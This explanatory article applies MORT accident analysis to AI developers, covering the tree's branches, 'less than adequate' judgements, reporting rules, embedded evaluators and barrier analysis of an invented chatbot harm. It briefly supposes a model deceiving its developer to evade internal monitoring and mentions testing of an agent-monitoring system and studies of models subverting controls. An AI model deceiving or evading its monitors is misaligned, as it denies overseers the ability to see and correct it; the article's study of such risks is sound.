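# Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) analysis applied to AI developer failures

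## What MORT is and how its tree is read

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a method for investigating accidents and for auditing a safety programme before an accident happens. Its core is a large tree diagram that sets out the elements of an ideal safety programme as branching questions. The tree has more than 1,500 elements, according to *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992). An investigator works down the branches, compares what an organisation did with each element, and marks as "less than adequate" (LTA) any that fell short of the criterion for that element. W. G. Johnson, who had recently retired as general manager of the US National Safety Council, developed the method for the US Atomic Energy Commission and wrote it up in 1973.

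MORT is of interest to AI developers because it helps an investigator look past any obvious last failure before a harmful release, such as a filter that missed something or an employee who was not watching, to decisions that managers made earlier. In March 2018 an Uber automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. But the board also listed contributing factors inside the company: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate mechanism against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works). All of these have a place on the MORT chart. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated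 Driving System Collison*, applied MORT to the crash together with other accident models.

Developers of language models also decide when to launch, who looks after a safeguard and which risks to accept. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from other safety-critical industries, including fault tree analysis and change analysis, which MORT builds on. Applying the chart to a model release still takes interpretation, because Johnson wrote its questions for sites with machinery, work crews and foremen.

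### Origin and editions

Johnson's work began in the late 1960s. The proposal for it argued that investigators need a picture of an ideal safety system before they can know what information to look for after an accident. The library record of *The management oversight and risk tree* (1973) lists the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Operational Safety as the client. Knox and Eicher and the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) instead say that the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) paid for the work, but ERDA did not exist until 1975, when it took over much of the commission's work. The mix-up probably arose because ERDA was the client by the time of Johnson's *Accident/Incident Investigation Manual* (1975), a companion to the tree. The Department of Energy replaced ERDA in 1977.

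Johnson sorted safety programmes into five levels:

1. Programmes that fall short of what the law and the safety codes require.
2. Programmes that just meet those requirements.
3. Programmes that also work from manuals and standards.
4. Advanced programmes, like those of leading industrial companies and of the agency itself.
5. A programme that did not yet exist. It would combine the "system safety" methods of the military and aerospace industries with the best workplace safety practice and with newer ideas from the behavioural and organisational sciences.

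He believed there was enough data to suggest that moving up one level might cut an enterprise's yearly rate of disastrous accidents by a factor of ten. The study's goal was therefore a tenfold improvement on the agency's record, which Knox and Eicher describe as already exemplary. They report no measured reduction that matches this goal. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, few studies have evaluated MORT, but Johnson reported that once people used the tree, investigations became more comprehensive and found supervisory and management deficiencies more systematically. Better investigations may lead to fewer accidents, but his finding does not establish that they do.

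The first version of the tree appeared in 1971. Johnson then tested it at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, where the main contractor, Aerojet Nuclear Company, had a well-established safety programme and was adapting techniques from NASA and the Department of Defense. He worked with three Aerojet employees, Robert Nertney, Jack Clark and Jack Ford, under a committee of the company's senior managers. After two years of trial use, they published a fuller text in 1973.

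That text openly gathers material of uneven quality. A passage that the NRI Foundation reproduces calls the system "an assemblage of individual ideas with varying degrees of proof". It ranks the support for an idea from strongest to weakest: scientific evidence, widespread professional conviction, scattered usage, common sense and "innovative hunch". The last two are included to fill gaps. So a practice's presence on the chart is not in itself evidence that it prevents accidents.

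The tree began as a graphical index to the 1973 document. According to the NRI Foundation, a separate user's manual condensed the document's 450 pages of main text into a 42-page question set with more than 120 references back to the original. Over time, the chart and the manual came to circulate without the long text, which contains most of the criteria for judging an answer.

A revised edition of Knox and Eicher's *MORT user's manual* came out in November 1976. The 1992 edition, their third revision, mainly added questions on human performance, such as whether job satisfaction and working habits support safe work. The US programme behind MORT ended that year. The NRI Foundation, based in the Netherlands, was set up in 1998 to keep the programme's results available. The foundation's first edition of the manual, in 2002, put the questions into British English and kept the 1992 structure.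 The second began as a translation into Dutch with the Royal Dutch Navy. The translators had to clarify the English before they could translate it, and some clarifications required changes to the tree itself. After two years of review between two teams, Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues (2009) published the result as the second edition of the *NRI MORT User's Manual*.

### The layout of the tree

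MORT uses the notation of fault trees. Lines connect each event to its possible causes below through a symbol called a gate. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

The top box of the tree holds the loss, which may be injuries, damage, cost, interrupted work or bad publicity. In an audit, it holds a loss that might occur. The tree divides below this box into "oversights and omissions" on the left and "assumed risks" on the right. Assumed risks, the R branch, are risks that the proper level of management analysed and decided to accept. Every factor starts on the left and moves to the R branch only when the investigator finds that such a decision took place, so a risk that nobody noticed cannot count as assumed.

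Oversights and omissions divide into two branches. The S branch holds specific control factors, meaning the barriers, controls and supervision that failed in the accident. The M branch holds management system factors, meaning the policy behind those controls, how the organisation carried it out, and how it assessed risk. Suppose a developer releases an updated chatbot, the output filter is not running in one version of the product, and a user is harmed. The missing filter belongs in S. If the company also had no rule requiring someone to confirm that the filter was running before a release, that omission belongs in M.

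An AND gate joins S and M. Read strictly, it means that a failed control produces a loss through oversight only if something in the management system has failed too. Knox and Eicher base this on experience, since the two had occurred together in the cases so far. They offer no proof, so it is a working rule. It helps stop an investigation from ending at the filter, or at the engineer who forgot about it. But it also assumes in advance that management failed, and an investigator who starts with that assumption and several hundred questions about management is likely to find a failure somewhere. The investigator still has to show that this failure contributed to the accident.

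In the S branch, time runs roughly from left to right and causes lead upwards from the bottom. The accident (SA1) is on one side and amelioration (SA2), the effort to limit the harm afterwards, is on the other. Four boxes under the accident cover the hazard, the barriers and controls, the person or thing exposed, and the chain of events that brought them together. The boxes labelled SC split the barriers from the controls and repeat the analysis for earlier events in the chain. The six SD boxes under controls cover most of what an organisation does day to day to keep work safe. The M branch is simpler at the top, with three boxes (MA1 to MA3), the last of which divides into four more (MB1 to MB4).

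The table gives the codes of the 1992 chart, with a plain meaning for each box.

| Code | Name on the chart | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SA1 | Accident | What happened, and to whom |
| SA2 | Amelioration | What people did afterwards to limit the harm, including telling officials and the public |
| SB1 | Potentially harmful energy flow or environmental condition | The hazard |
| SB2 | Barriers and controls | Whatever should have kept the hazard away from people and things of value |
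| SB3 | Vulnerable people or objects | The target: the person or thing the hazard could harm |
| SB4 | Events and energy flows leading to accident | The steps by which the hazard became an accident |
| SD1 | Technical information systems | Whether knowledge and warning signs reached the people who had to act |
| SD2 | Facility functional operability | Whether equipment, procedures and people were fit to start |
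| SD3 | Maintenance | Whether someone planned the upkeep and did it |
| SD4 | Inspection | Whether someone planned the checks and did them |
| SD5 | Supervision | Whether the immediate supervisor had the time, training and help to find and correct hazards; also errors in the work itself |
| SD6 | Higher supervision services | Whether upper management gave supervisors resources, standards and answers |
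| MA1 | Policy | Whether a current written policy covers the major problems likely to arise |
| MA2 | Implementation | Whether responsibilities, budgets and directives put the policy into effect |
| MA3 | Risk assessment system | Whether managers get the information they need to judge the risk that remains |
| MB1 | Goals | Whether safety goals are demanding, specific and free of conflict |
| MB2 | Technical information system | The SD1 questions again, for the organisation as a whole |
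| MB3 | Hazard analysis process | Finding hazards and designing against them, from planning to disposal |
| MB4 | Program review | Whether anyone measures the safety programme against its own ideals |

Below these boxes, lower-case letters and numbers mark each step down. SD5, supervision, leads to performance errors (a5), errors in an assigned task (b3), one person's performance on that task (c14), the person's training (d15), and finally whether anyone checked that the training was still current (e19). An investigator who starts with "the operator made a mistake" arrives, five steps later, at a question about the employer. Knox and Eicher write that experience had shown that few "unsafe acts" were the worker's fault. They tell analysts not to assign an unsafe act until they have shown that the hazard analysis, the supervision and the review of procedures were all adequate.

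Triangles on the chart mark transfers, where a set of questions from one branch applies again in another, as SD1 does under MB2. This repetition is partly to save drawing space and partly deliberate, since Knox and Eicher think it better to ask the right question twice than to miss it. Symbols numbered R1 to R7 mark places where a shortcoming might turn out to be an assumed risk. R3, for instance, is next to the question of whether the organisation provided a barrier at all.

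The codes differ between editions. In the 1992 edition, barriers and controls are SB2, and vulnerable people or objects are SB3. The 2009 edition swaps these two codes. Appicharla's study of the Uber crash uses the 2009 manual, so a reader who looks up the study's codes on the older chart can find the wrong box.

### Working through the chart

Before using the tree, the investigator traces the accident. The standard method is Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis, which breaks the accident into a series of unwanted transfers of energy and lists the barriers and controls that should have stopped each one. The investigator records this analysis on a separate sheet, then works through the questions on the chart, starting at the top and reasoning backwards in time through the S branch. The S questions are in the past tense because they presume an accident, but the M questions are in the present tense,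 as if for an audit, so an accident investigator has to rephrase them.

Investigators record their answers on the tree with coloured pens. Knox and Eicher advise treating every box as blue at the start, which means the investigator does not yet know enough to judge it. The investigator then marks deficient boxes red and adequate ones green, and puts a black cross through any that do not apply. Boxes stay blue if the information never arrives. In the invented chatbot case, maintenance (SD3) would turn red if the company had no plan for checking that its filters were still running. Operational readiness (SD2) might stay blue if the company would not release its launch records. The question about transporting the injured to hospital would probably get a cross.

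The blue boxes deserve as much attention as the red ones. Knox and Eicher note that an accident report written without MORT often seems complete on first reading, but that a second reading alongside the chart reveals gaps. They also recommend using the chart informally, writing notes in the margins and drawing in a new section if the accident involves something the tree lacks. The coloured chart is a working paper, and the analyst writes the report separately.

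A small trial published by the Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service, gives an idea of the effort involved. A team tried MORT on the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Detailed chronologies already existed, so the team did not use the method to work out the order of events. The energy trace took a two-hour conference call. In it, the team identified 12 barriers and controls and a chain of seven unwanted transfers, from the overfilling of a tower with a liquid called raffinate to the flying fragments that killed people in nearby trailers. The team then took only one of the seven transfers through the tree. A complete analysis would have repeated the questions for every barrier and control, though the Joint Research Centre expected the work to speed up as answers recurred. Even in the partial run, the team could not answer some questions straight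 away, including some about whether anyone had verified that the plant was ready before start-up.

The team found paper and pencil cumbersome for a case of this size and moved the questions into mind-mapping software. It also concluded that single branches can give useful results when applied alone, which makes the method more practical for an investigator who wants to examine only the launch decision at an AI company, for example.

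### How MORT differs from a fault tree

MORT looks like a fault tree and follows most of the same drawing rules, but it serves a different purpose. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event in one system and builds a new tree for it, asking at each step what would be sufficient to cause the event above. Ideally, the branches end at components with measured failure rates.

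Analysts can use the gates to calculate the probability of a failure. Suppose a harmful answer reaches a user only if an automatic filter and a human reviewer both miss it. If the filter misses one harmful answer in ten, the reviewer misses one in a hundred, and the two fail independently, the probability at the AND gate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If either failure were enough to cause harm, the probability at the OR gate would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109, or about one in nine.

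MORT does not support such calculations. Its tree is already drawn and is the same for every organisation, and it ends in judgements of adequate or less than adequate (LTA). Nobody has a failure rate for "policy LTA". It would also be unsafe to treat the boxes as independent, because one weak budget decision can damage maintenance, training and supervision together. Knox and Eicher accordingly describe the evaluation as qualitative, and they ask for less precision about the timing of events when extending the MORT chart than when building a fault tree.

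Fault tree analysis and MORT are each likely to catch things the other misses. A fault tree contains only what its builder thought of, and an engineer drawing one for a chatbot's filter might not think to include the filter's maintenance budget, whereas the MORT chart already includes budgets. But the chart dates from 1992 and doesn't describe how a particular filter lets a particular request through, so the investigator also needs to analyse the system itself. The chart allows for this with a question under MB3 about whether the organisation has people who can carry out fault tree analysis and similar methods, and whether it uses them.

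## What "less than adequate" means when the system is AI

A "less than adequate" (LTA) mark is the analyst's judgement and does not mean that anyone broke a rule. Knox and Eicher concede that it is "partly subjective", because it depends on which criteria the analyst chooses and how the analyst applies them. They expect the tree's structure to remove much of the personal bias, but not all.

The MORT chart gives an analyst questions to ask but no criteria for judging what is adequate. Johnson's 1973 text contains thousands of these criteria, drawn from codes, manuals, the safety literature and the best parts of programmes around the world. None of them is specific to AI, so anyone applying MORT to an AI developer has to find criteria elsewhere.

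An LTA finding that explains an accident rests on three premises:

1. Investigators know what an adequate programme looks like.
2. The developer departed from it.
3. The departure contributed to the harm.

### Is there a known ideal for AI?

The nuclear power and aviation industries built up their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI developers have had much less time, and some of the risks they plan for have not yet appeared.

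Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, nevertheless did something close to what Johnson did by comparing real organisations with an ideal taken largely from other high-risk industries. They used 65 weighted criteria to score the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which are the published policies explaining how each company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

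With these criteria, an analyst would mark most boxes red for every developer, even those that had not had an accident, so the chart would not help much in explaining why a particular release went wrong. The best practice among peers is a fairer standard, because at least one company has already committed to it, but it is much more useful for some boxes than for others. On governance, the best scores across the 12 companies add up to 75%, against a median of 20%. On risk analysis and evaluation, they add up to only 28%, against a median of 17%. An analyst therefore has good grounds for marking a missing internal audit as LTA, because other industries have long relied on audits, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for theirs. The analyst has far less basis for judging whether a developer estimated a new model's risks well enough.

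Under technical information systems (SD1), Knox and Eicher separate problems with a known precedent from problems without one. If there is a precedent, the analyst checks whether people could get the relevant codes, manuals and experts. If there is none, the analyst checks whether anyone investigated similar incidents or did research to fill the gap. Under higher supervision (SD6), the analyst checks whether management wrote an adequate standard of its own where no outside code applies. These are probably the most usable MORT criteria for the newer parts of AI safety. It is fair to check whether a developer looked for a method that nobody had invented, even though it would be unfair to fault the developer for lacking it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

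The premise therefore holds reasonably well for management practices such as audits and clear lines of responsibility, but it is weak for the technical assessment of new models.

### One question, three yardsticks

An analyst who accepts that some standard exists still has to pick one. There are three obvious candidates:

- **The developer's own framework.** The company wrote it, so the company can hardly complain that it is unfair.
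- **The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.** Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, including some on accepting risk.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind.

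One question under amelioration (SA2) is whether the organisation gave the facts of an accident to the proper officials accurately and on time. Suppose a user dies after following a chatbot's advice, and the developer tells the authorities 12 days after finding out.

That is late under the EU rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Act's reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Code also sets ten days for a death, so the box is red. NIST's framework contains no deadline. An analyst using it would check whether the company had a documented process for handling and communicating incidents, and whether staff followed it. If so, the box could be green.

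The answer under the developer's own framework depends on the framework's wording. Breaking a promise to notify officials within a week would make the box red, but a promise to notify them "as appropriate" would be almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used similarly vague phrases for significant actions such as pausing development. Perversely, a developer that makes precise promises is therefore easier to mark LTA than one that makes vague ones.

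The answers also differ when nobody is hurt. Suppose a model deceives its developer to get around internal monitoring during ordinary work, and the company tells no one. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, so the company probably doesn't have to report the deception to the EU. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, requires a report within 15 days if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Knox and Eicher use the word "incident" for this kind of event, in which a barrier or control fails without consequences, and the MORT chart includes questions about whether the organisation collects and studies near misses. A MORT analyst can therefore treat the evasion as worth investigating whether or not the law required a report.

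None of these standards is clearly right for every box, so it makes sense to write the chosen standard next to each red mark. Readers can then see whether the company broke the law, broke its own promise or only did less than its best competitor.

### Showing that the developer departed from the standard

Even a precise framework is only evidence of what a company has committed to do. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their scores, which measure whether written commitments exist, not how well companies carry them out. A company may ignore a good written rule or follow a sound practice that it never published.

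Companies also revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and they note that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable update from a retreat when a company publishes no change log. An investigator has to find the version in force on the day of the launch decision. If the company had dropped a commitment the month before, the launch did not depart from the framework, but the decision to drop it may belong under policy (MA1).

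SB 53 gives these documents some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A MORT analyst faces the same difficulty with discretionary wording. If a policy says only that managers "may consider" delaying a launch, going ahead with the launch does not breach it. The analyst can still mark the policy itself as LTA because it is too vague to guide anyone, but that is a separate finding and needs a criterion from outside the policy.

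### Showing that the departure mattered

To call a red box a cause, the analyst also needs a reason to think that the harm would have been less likely or less severe if that element had been adequate.

In the earlier invented case, a developer released a chatbot update with the output filter switched off in one version of the product. Suppose the investigator finds that no rule required anyone to confirm that the filter was running, and that the company had no internal audit. The link between the missing rule and the harm is direct and can be checked. If similar companies require this check and it regularly finds disabled filters, there is a strong case that the missing rule contributed to the harm. If the usual check covers only the main version of the product, the rule might have made no difference. The missing audit is linked to the harm less directly. An auditor might have noticed the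 missing rule, but only if the audit covered release procedures and took place before the update.

It also helps to compare the developer with companies that did not have the accident. If seven of 12 developers lack a commitment to internal audit, that lack alone cannot explain why one of them released a product without its filter. It may still have contributed, but the analyst should not treat it as the explanation just because it appears on the chart.

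### Hindsight

Because investigators know the outcome, a warning that was one of hundreds can look obvious to them, and a decision that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time can look reckless.

One rule in the manual seems to build this problem into the method. Under operational readiness (SD2), Knox and Eicher treat the accident as "prima facie evidence that the system was not operationally ready", meaning evidence that stands unless rebutted. This presumption is meant to let the analyst move on to finding out whether the problem lay in the equipment, the procedures or the people.

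How strong this evidence is depends on how often a well-prepared system has accidents. By Bayes' rule, an accident multiplies the odds that a system was unready by

P(accident | unready) ÷ P(accident | ready).

Suppose a properly prepared plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and a poorly prepared one has a 20% chance. An accident is 20 times as likely at the poorly prepared plant, so it is strong evidence that a plant wasn't ready. Now suppose a chatbot receives ten million dangerous requests a month and a properly working filter misses one in a million. The developer should expect about ten harmful answers a month, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. With a bad filter, the chance is practically 100%. Because a harmful answer is almost equally likely in both cases, a single one is almost no evidence of whether the product was ready.

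These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is real. Every launch of a product with many millions of users would count as less than adequate under the manual's rule. The rule makes more sense when the evidence is a rate, such as 1,000 harmful answers in a month instead of ten, or an event that should almost never happen, such as the filter not running at all.

MORT's main answer to complaints about unfair judgement is that, as Knox and Eicher write, the emphasis throughout is on what failed in the management system, "not who". To protect individuals, they add that judging a supervisor's decision is retrospective and "must be fairly considered", and that the task is easier if the organisation had defined the limits of the supervisor's authority beforehand. The analyst should also ask what anyone could reasonably have expected of that supervisor, given the time and budget that higher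 management allowed.

Calling a launch policy less than adequate (LTA), instead of calling the launch manager careless, protects well against scapegoating. It does much less to prevent hindsight bias, because the investigator still knows the outcome and can judge an organisation by it just as easily as a person. It can even make the judgement less cautious, since nobody in particular seems to suffer from it.

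A better defence is to set the criterion before looking at the decision. The investigator can limit the analysis to standards and warnings that existed on the launch date, and ask the same questions about a few earlier launches that went well. If those launches have the same red boxes, the boxes probably describe how the company normally works more than what went wrong this time. Those normal practices may still be worth fixing, but they are a weaker explanation of the accident.

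### How well MORT has performed in practice

Johnson's report that investigations became more complete once people used the tree is encouraging, but Johnson also devised the method. The ILO Encyclopaedia, citing a 1993 chapter by K. Ruuhilehto, summarises more independent evaluations of MORT in Finnish industry. The limits found in those evaluations are quite serious for an investigator with a deadline.

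The method was slow and needed experts. It did not help people spot immediate risks from failures and disturbances. It also had no way to set priorities, so someone had to evaluate the results further before turning them into a to-do list. An AI developer could finish an analysis with 40 red boxes and no indication of whether to start with the filter's maintenance plan or the wording of the safety policy. The slowness may matter more for AI than it did for Finnish factories, since a developer may have replaced the model by the time the analysis is ready.

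The encyclopaedia also describes MORT as best suited to large, bureaucratic organisations, because its ideal is an organisation with clear goals and defined lines of authority. Some AI developers are now large, but a laboratory where six people make every decision together might be rated poorly for lacking written responsibilities even though everyone knows who does what. The analyst would have to decide whether "less than adequate" refers to missing documents or to actual confusion about roles.

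If the judgement is partly subjective, the obvious measure is how often two analysts agree. The ILO Encyclopaedia stresses the need for agreement and mentions a US programme to train and certify analysts, but it gives no figure for how often they agree. The test would not be hard to run. Two trained analysts would separately colour the same chart from the same evidence, then compare the results.

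But raw agreement would be misleading, particularly for AI. Suppose each analyst marks 80 of 100 boxes red and 20 green, and they agree on 76. Two people marking at random in those proportions would agree on 68 boxes on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The low scores that AI companies received against an ideal programme suggest that their charts would be mostly red, which is when raw agreement overstates the method's reliability most.

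Until someone produces such figures, analysts can at least make their judgements easy to check. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective, and they published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. In SMORT, a method derived from MORT and used in Scandinavia, a group makes the judgements about management, which then go through a quality control procedure. Either practice would suit a MORT analysis of an AI developer.

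### What outsiders can see

Most people who investigate AI incidents work from news reports and company statements. Anyone applying MORT to the Uber crash can use a federal accident investigation, but few other AI incidents have received a similar investigation.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, show how little public incident reports can establish. They had experts label 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, by the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. The experts marked 51% of the labels as only "potential" and the rest as "known". The known share is probably lower for causes alone, because the total includes the system's goal, which is nearly always known. The labels did not cover management.

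An investigator needs internal records to fill in the M branch. Sidhu and colleagues, citing NIST, list design changes made after release, documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks, oversight structures, and the routes by which people approve decisions or escalate concerns. Outsiders rarely have any of these, so most management boxes have to stay blue. Failing to find a policy is not evidence that none exists, and colouring boxes red on that basis would give the worst results to whichever company publishes least.

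Testing the finished model doesn't solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. These are largely S-branch and M-branch questions, and a short visit can answer some of them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An analyst could mark the monitoring boxes on that evidence, but would still know little about the budget or supervision behind them.

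Evaluators began to get longer access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to staff. This would let them examine a good part of the chart, including hazard analysis (MB3) and perhaps supervision (SD5). In October Anthropic gave METR this kind of access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace.

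OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, the tests it uses to detect behaviour such as deception. In MORT terms, Transluce will mainly examine the quality of inspection (SD4). It has no evident brief to look at who approved a launch or how managers divided the budget.

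NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

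A MORT analysis needs analysts who can see the evidence and readers who can check the judgement. METR publishes its own conclusions when it assesses Anthropic. The company cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact sensitive material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

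Readers would have to take an LTA judgement published on those terms largely on trust. They would see that a box was red but could not judge whether they would have coloured it the same way. METR has the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a comparable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A published MORT chart could likewise distinguish red boxes whose evidence readers can inspect from those whose evidence the company has withheld.

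## Energy, barriers and targets when the hazard is a model's output

Knox and Eicher define an accident as an unwanted transfer of energy, or a harmful environmental condition, that injures people or damages property or the process because barriers or controls were missing or inadequate. If a worker falls from a platform that has no guard rail, the energy is that of the fall, the target is the worker, and the missing barrier is the rail. The System Safety Development Center's *Barrier analysis*, a companion guide to MORT, tells investigators to look for all three in every accident.

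The energy model of accidents is older than MORT. According to Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, Gibson pioneered it in 1961 and Haddon developed it into ten strategies for preventing accidents. Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, write that it is the most widely applied theory of accidents in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, which handles huge amounts of energy. A chatbot's answer carries almost no energy, so applying the energy model to AI means treating the answer itself as the hazard that must not reach the target.

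In its safety glossary, the Department of Energy (2006) counts procedures, supervision, warning devices, knowledge and skills as barriers, so a barrier need not be physical. This makes the idea easier to apply to AI developers, whose safeguards are mostly software, rules and people.

### Tracing the energy and testing each barrier

Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis works backwards from the harm, one transfer at a time:

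1. Pick one transfer and name the energy or harmful condition involved.
2. Name the person or thing it reached.
3. List every barrier and control that kept the two apart, or should have.
4. Find out whether each one existed, whether people used it and whether it worked.
5. Go back to the transfer before it and repeat.
6. Take each transfer through the MORT chart to find out why its barriers and controls were inadequate.

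The NRI Foundation considers barrier analysis integral to MORT but notes that people can also use it alone. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, in System Safety for the 21st Century, lists project plans and drawings as the main inputs, so a developer could run the analysis without an accident, on a product that is still being designed.

The chart has four positions for a barrier under box SC2. For a grinding wheel, the barriers might be a hood over the wheel (on the source), a screen in front of it (between source and target), safety glasses (on the target) and a rule that keeps other workers away while the wheel is turning (separation in time or space). Knox and Eicher call a rule like this a "paper barrier" because the separation depends on a written procedure.

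At each position, the investigator chooses among four answers:

- **No barrier was possible.** This ends the line of questions, but the right level of management must have accepted the risk of a design without a barrier.
- **The barrier failed.** It was in place and in use but did not work as intended.
- **The organisation did not provide one.** A barrier was possible, and the investigator checks whether a manager with the authority to do so had accepted the risk of going without it.
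- **The organisation provided one, but someone misused it.** Knox and Eicher give the example of a worker who has safety glasses and uses them improperly. The investigator then moves to the questions about errors in a task, which lead to training and supervision.

These four positions cover only part of Johnson's original list of 12 barriers. Knox and Eicher treat the first five on that list as matters of concept and design. An investigator who looks only at the four positions could therefore fail to ask whether the organisation needed to create the hazard at all. For an AI developer, the question could be whether it needed to offer health advice.

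### A chatbot case

An investigator could analyze the invented chatbot case in the same way, though the mapping is an illustration and does not come from the MORT literature. Suppose the phone app is the version running without its output filter. A user with a heart condition asks whether it is safe to stop taking a prescribed medicine that causes dizziness. The chatbot wrongly says it is. The user stops taking the medicine and has a stroke nine days later.

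| Position | Safeguard | What the investigator finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the source | Training that teaches the model to refer questions about stopping medicines to a doctor | The developer trained the model this way, but the model answered the question itself | Failed |
| Between source and target | A filter that checks answers for dangerous medical advice | It runs on the website, but nobody set it up in the phone app | Not provided |
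| On the target | A notice advising users to check medical advice with a doctor | The notice appeared, and the user went ahead anyway | Failed |
| On the target | Something to protect the body when a patient misses doses | The developer has no way of offering this | None possible |
| Separation in time | A two-week trial with a few users, so that staff can read complaints before the full release | The trial took place, but the employee reading the complaints skipped those from the phone app | Provided but misused |

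Some of these entries could go elsewhere. For example, an investigator might put the notice between the source and the target. Knox and Eicher say that an investigator doesn't need to classify barriers strictly by position, as long as they consider every one.

If the filter was "not provided" in the app, the investigator looks for a manager who knowingly accepted the gap. If the filter was running but missed the hazardous output, the investigator looks for a technical fault. Yang and Haugen divide an active barrier into a sensor, a decision process and an actuator, which in this filter would be the parts that read the output, judge it and block it. Each part can fail separately and has a different remedy.

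The chart handles the notice badly because its questions about misuse assume a worker whom the employer trains and supervises, but a chatbot's user is a customer. It would be odd to record the user's decision as a task error and then ask about the user's supervisor. "Failed" is a better answer, because developers should expect many people to ignore a notice that appears beneath every reply.

"None possible" is the answer most open to abuse. Under the chart's wording, it is correct only if no barrier on the source was possible, not even a partial one that stops nine wrong answers in ten. A developer might misuse it by arguing that no barrier was possible because nobody knows how to train a model that never gives wrong medical advice.

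Several imperfect barriers can offer strong protection, but only if they miss different things. If the model's training prevents 90% of dangerous medical answers and the filter catches 90% of the rest, only 1% reach users. But if the developer built both from the same set of examples, the filter may miss the same answers that the training failed to prevent. In the worst case, it catches none of them and 10% reach users. The table would still show two barriers, so the investigator also needs to ask what they have in common.

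A barrier that performs well in tests may also perform much worse in use. Yang and Haugen give the example of blowout preventers, the devices that seal an oil well in an emergency. A Norwegian industry guideline requires a failure rate of between 0.1% and 1% when they are needed. Someone pressed the activation button in 11 cases on deep-water rigs, and the well came under control in only six. If the true failure rate were 1% and the cases were independent, the chance of five or more failures in 11 would be less than one in 20 million. The guideline's figure covers only the device, but controlling the well also depended on everything else that had to go right during the emergency. A filter's test score has the same limitation, and it also doesn't show whether anyone maintains the filter after launch.

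People can be barriers too, like the operator in Uber's test vehicle or the employee reading complaints in the chatbot case. Yang and Haugen describe several ways people fail as sensors. For example, people may notice a sign without appreciating what it means, or set it aside because it conflicts with what they already believe. An employee who thinks the filter is running everywhere might read a complaint about dangerous advice and assume the user misunderstood. A second reader with the same belief would add little protection.

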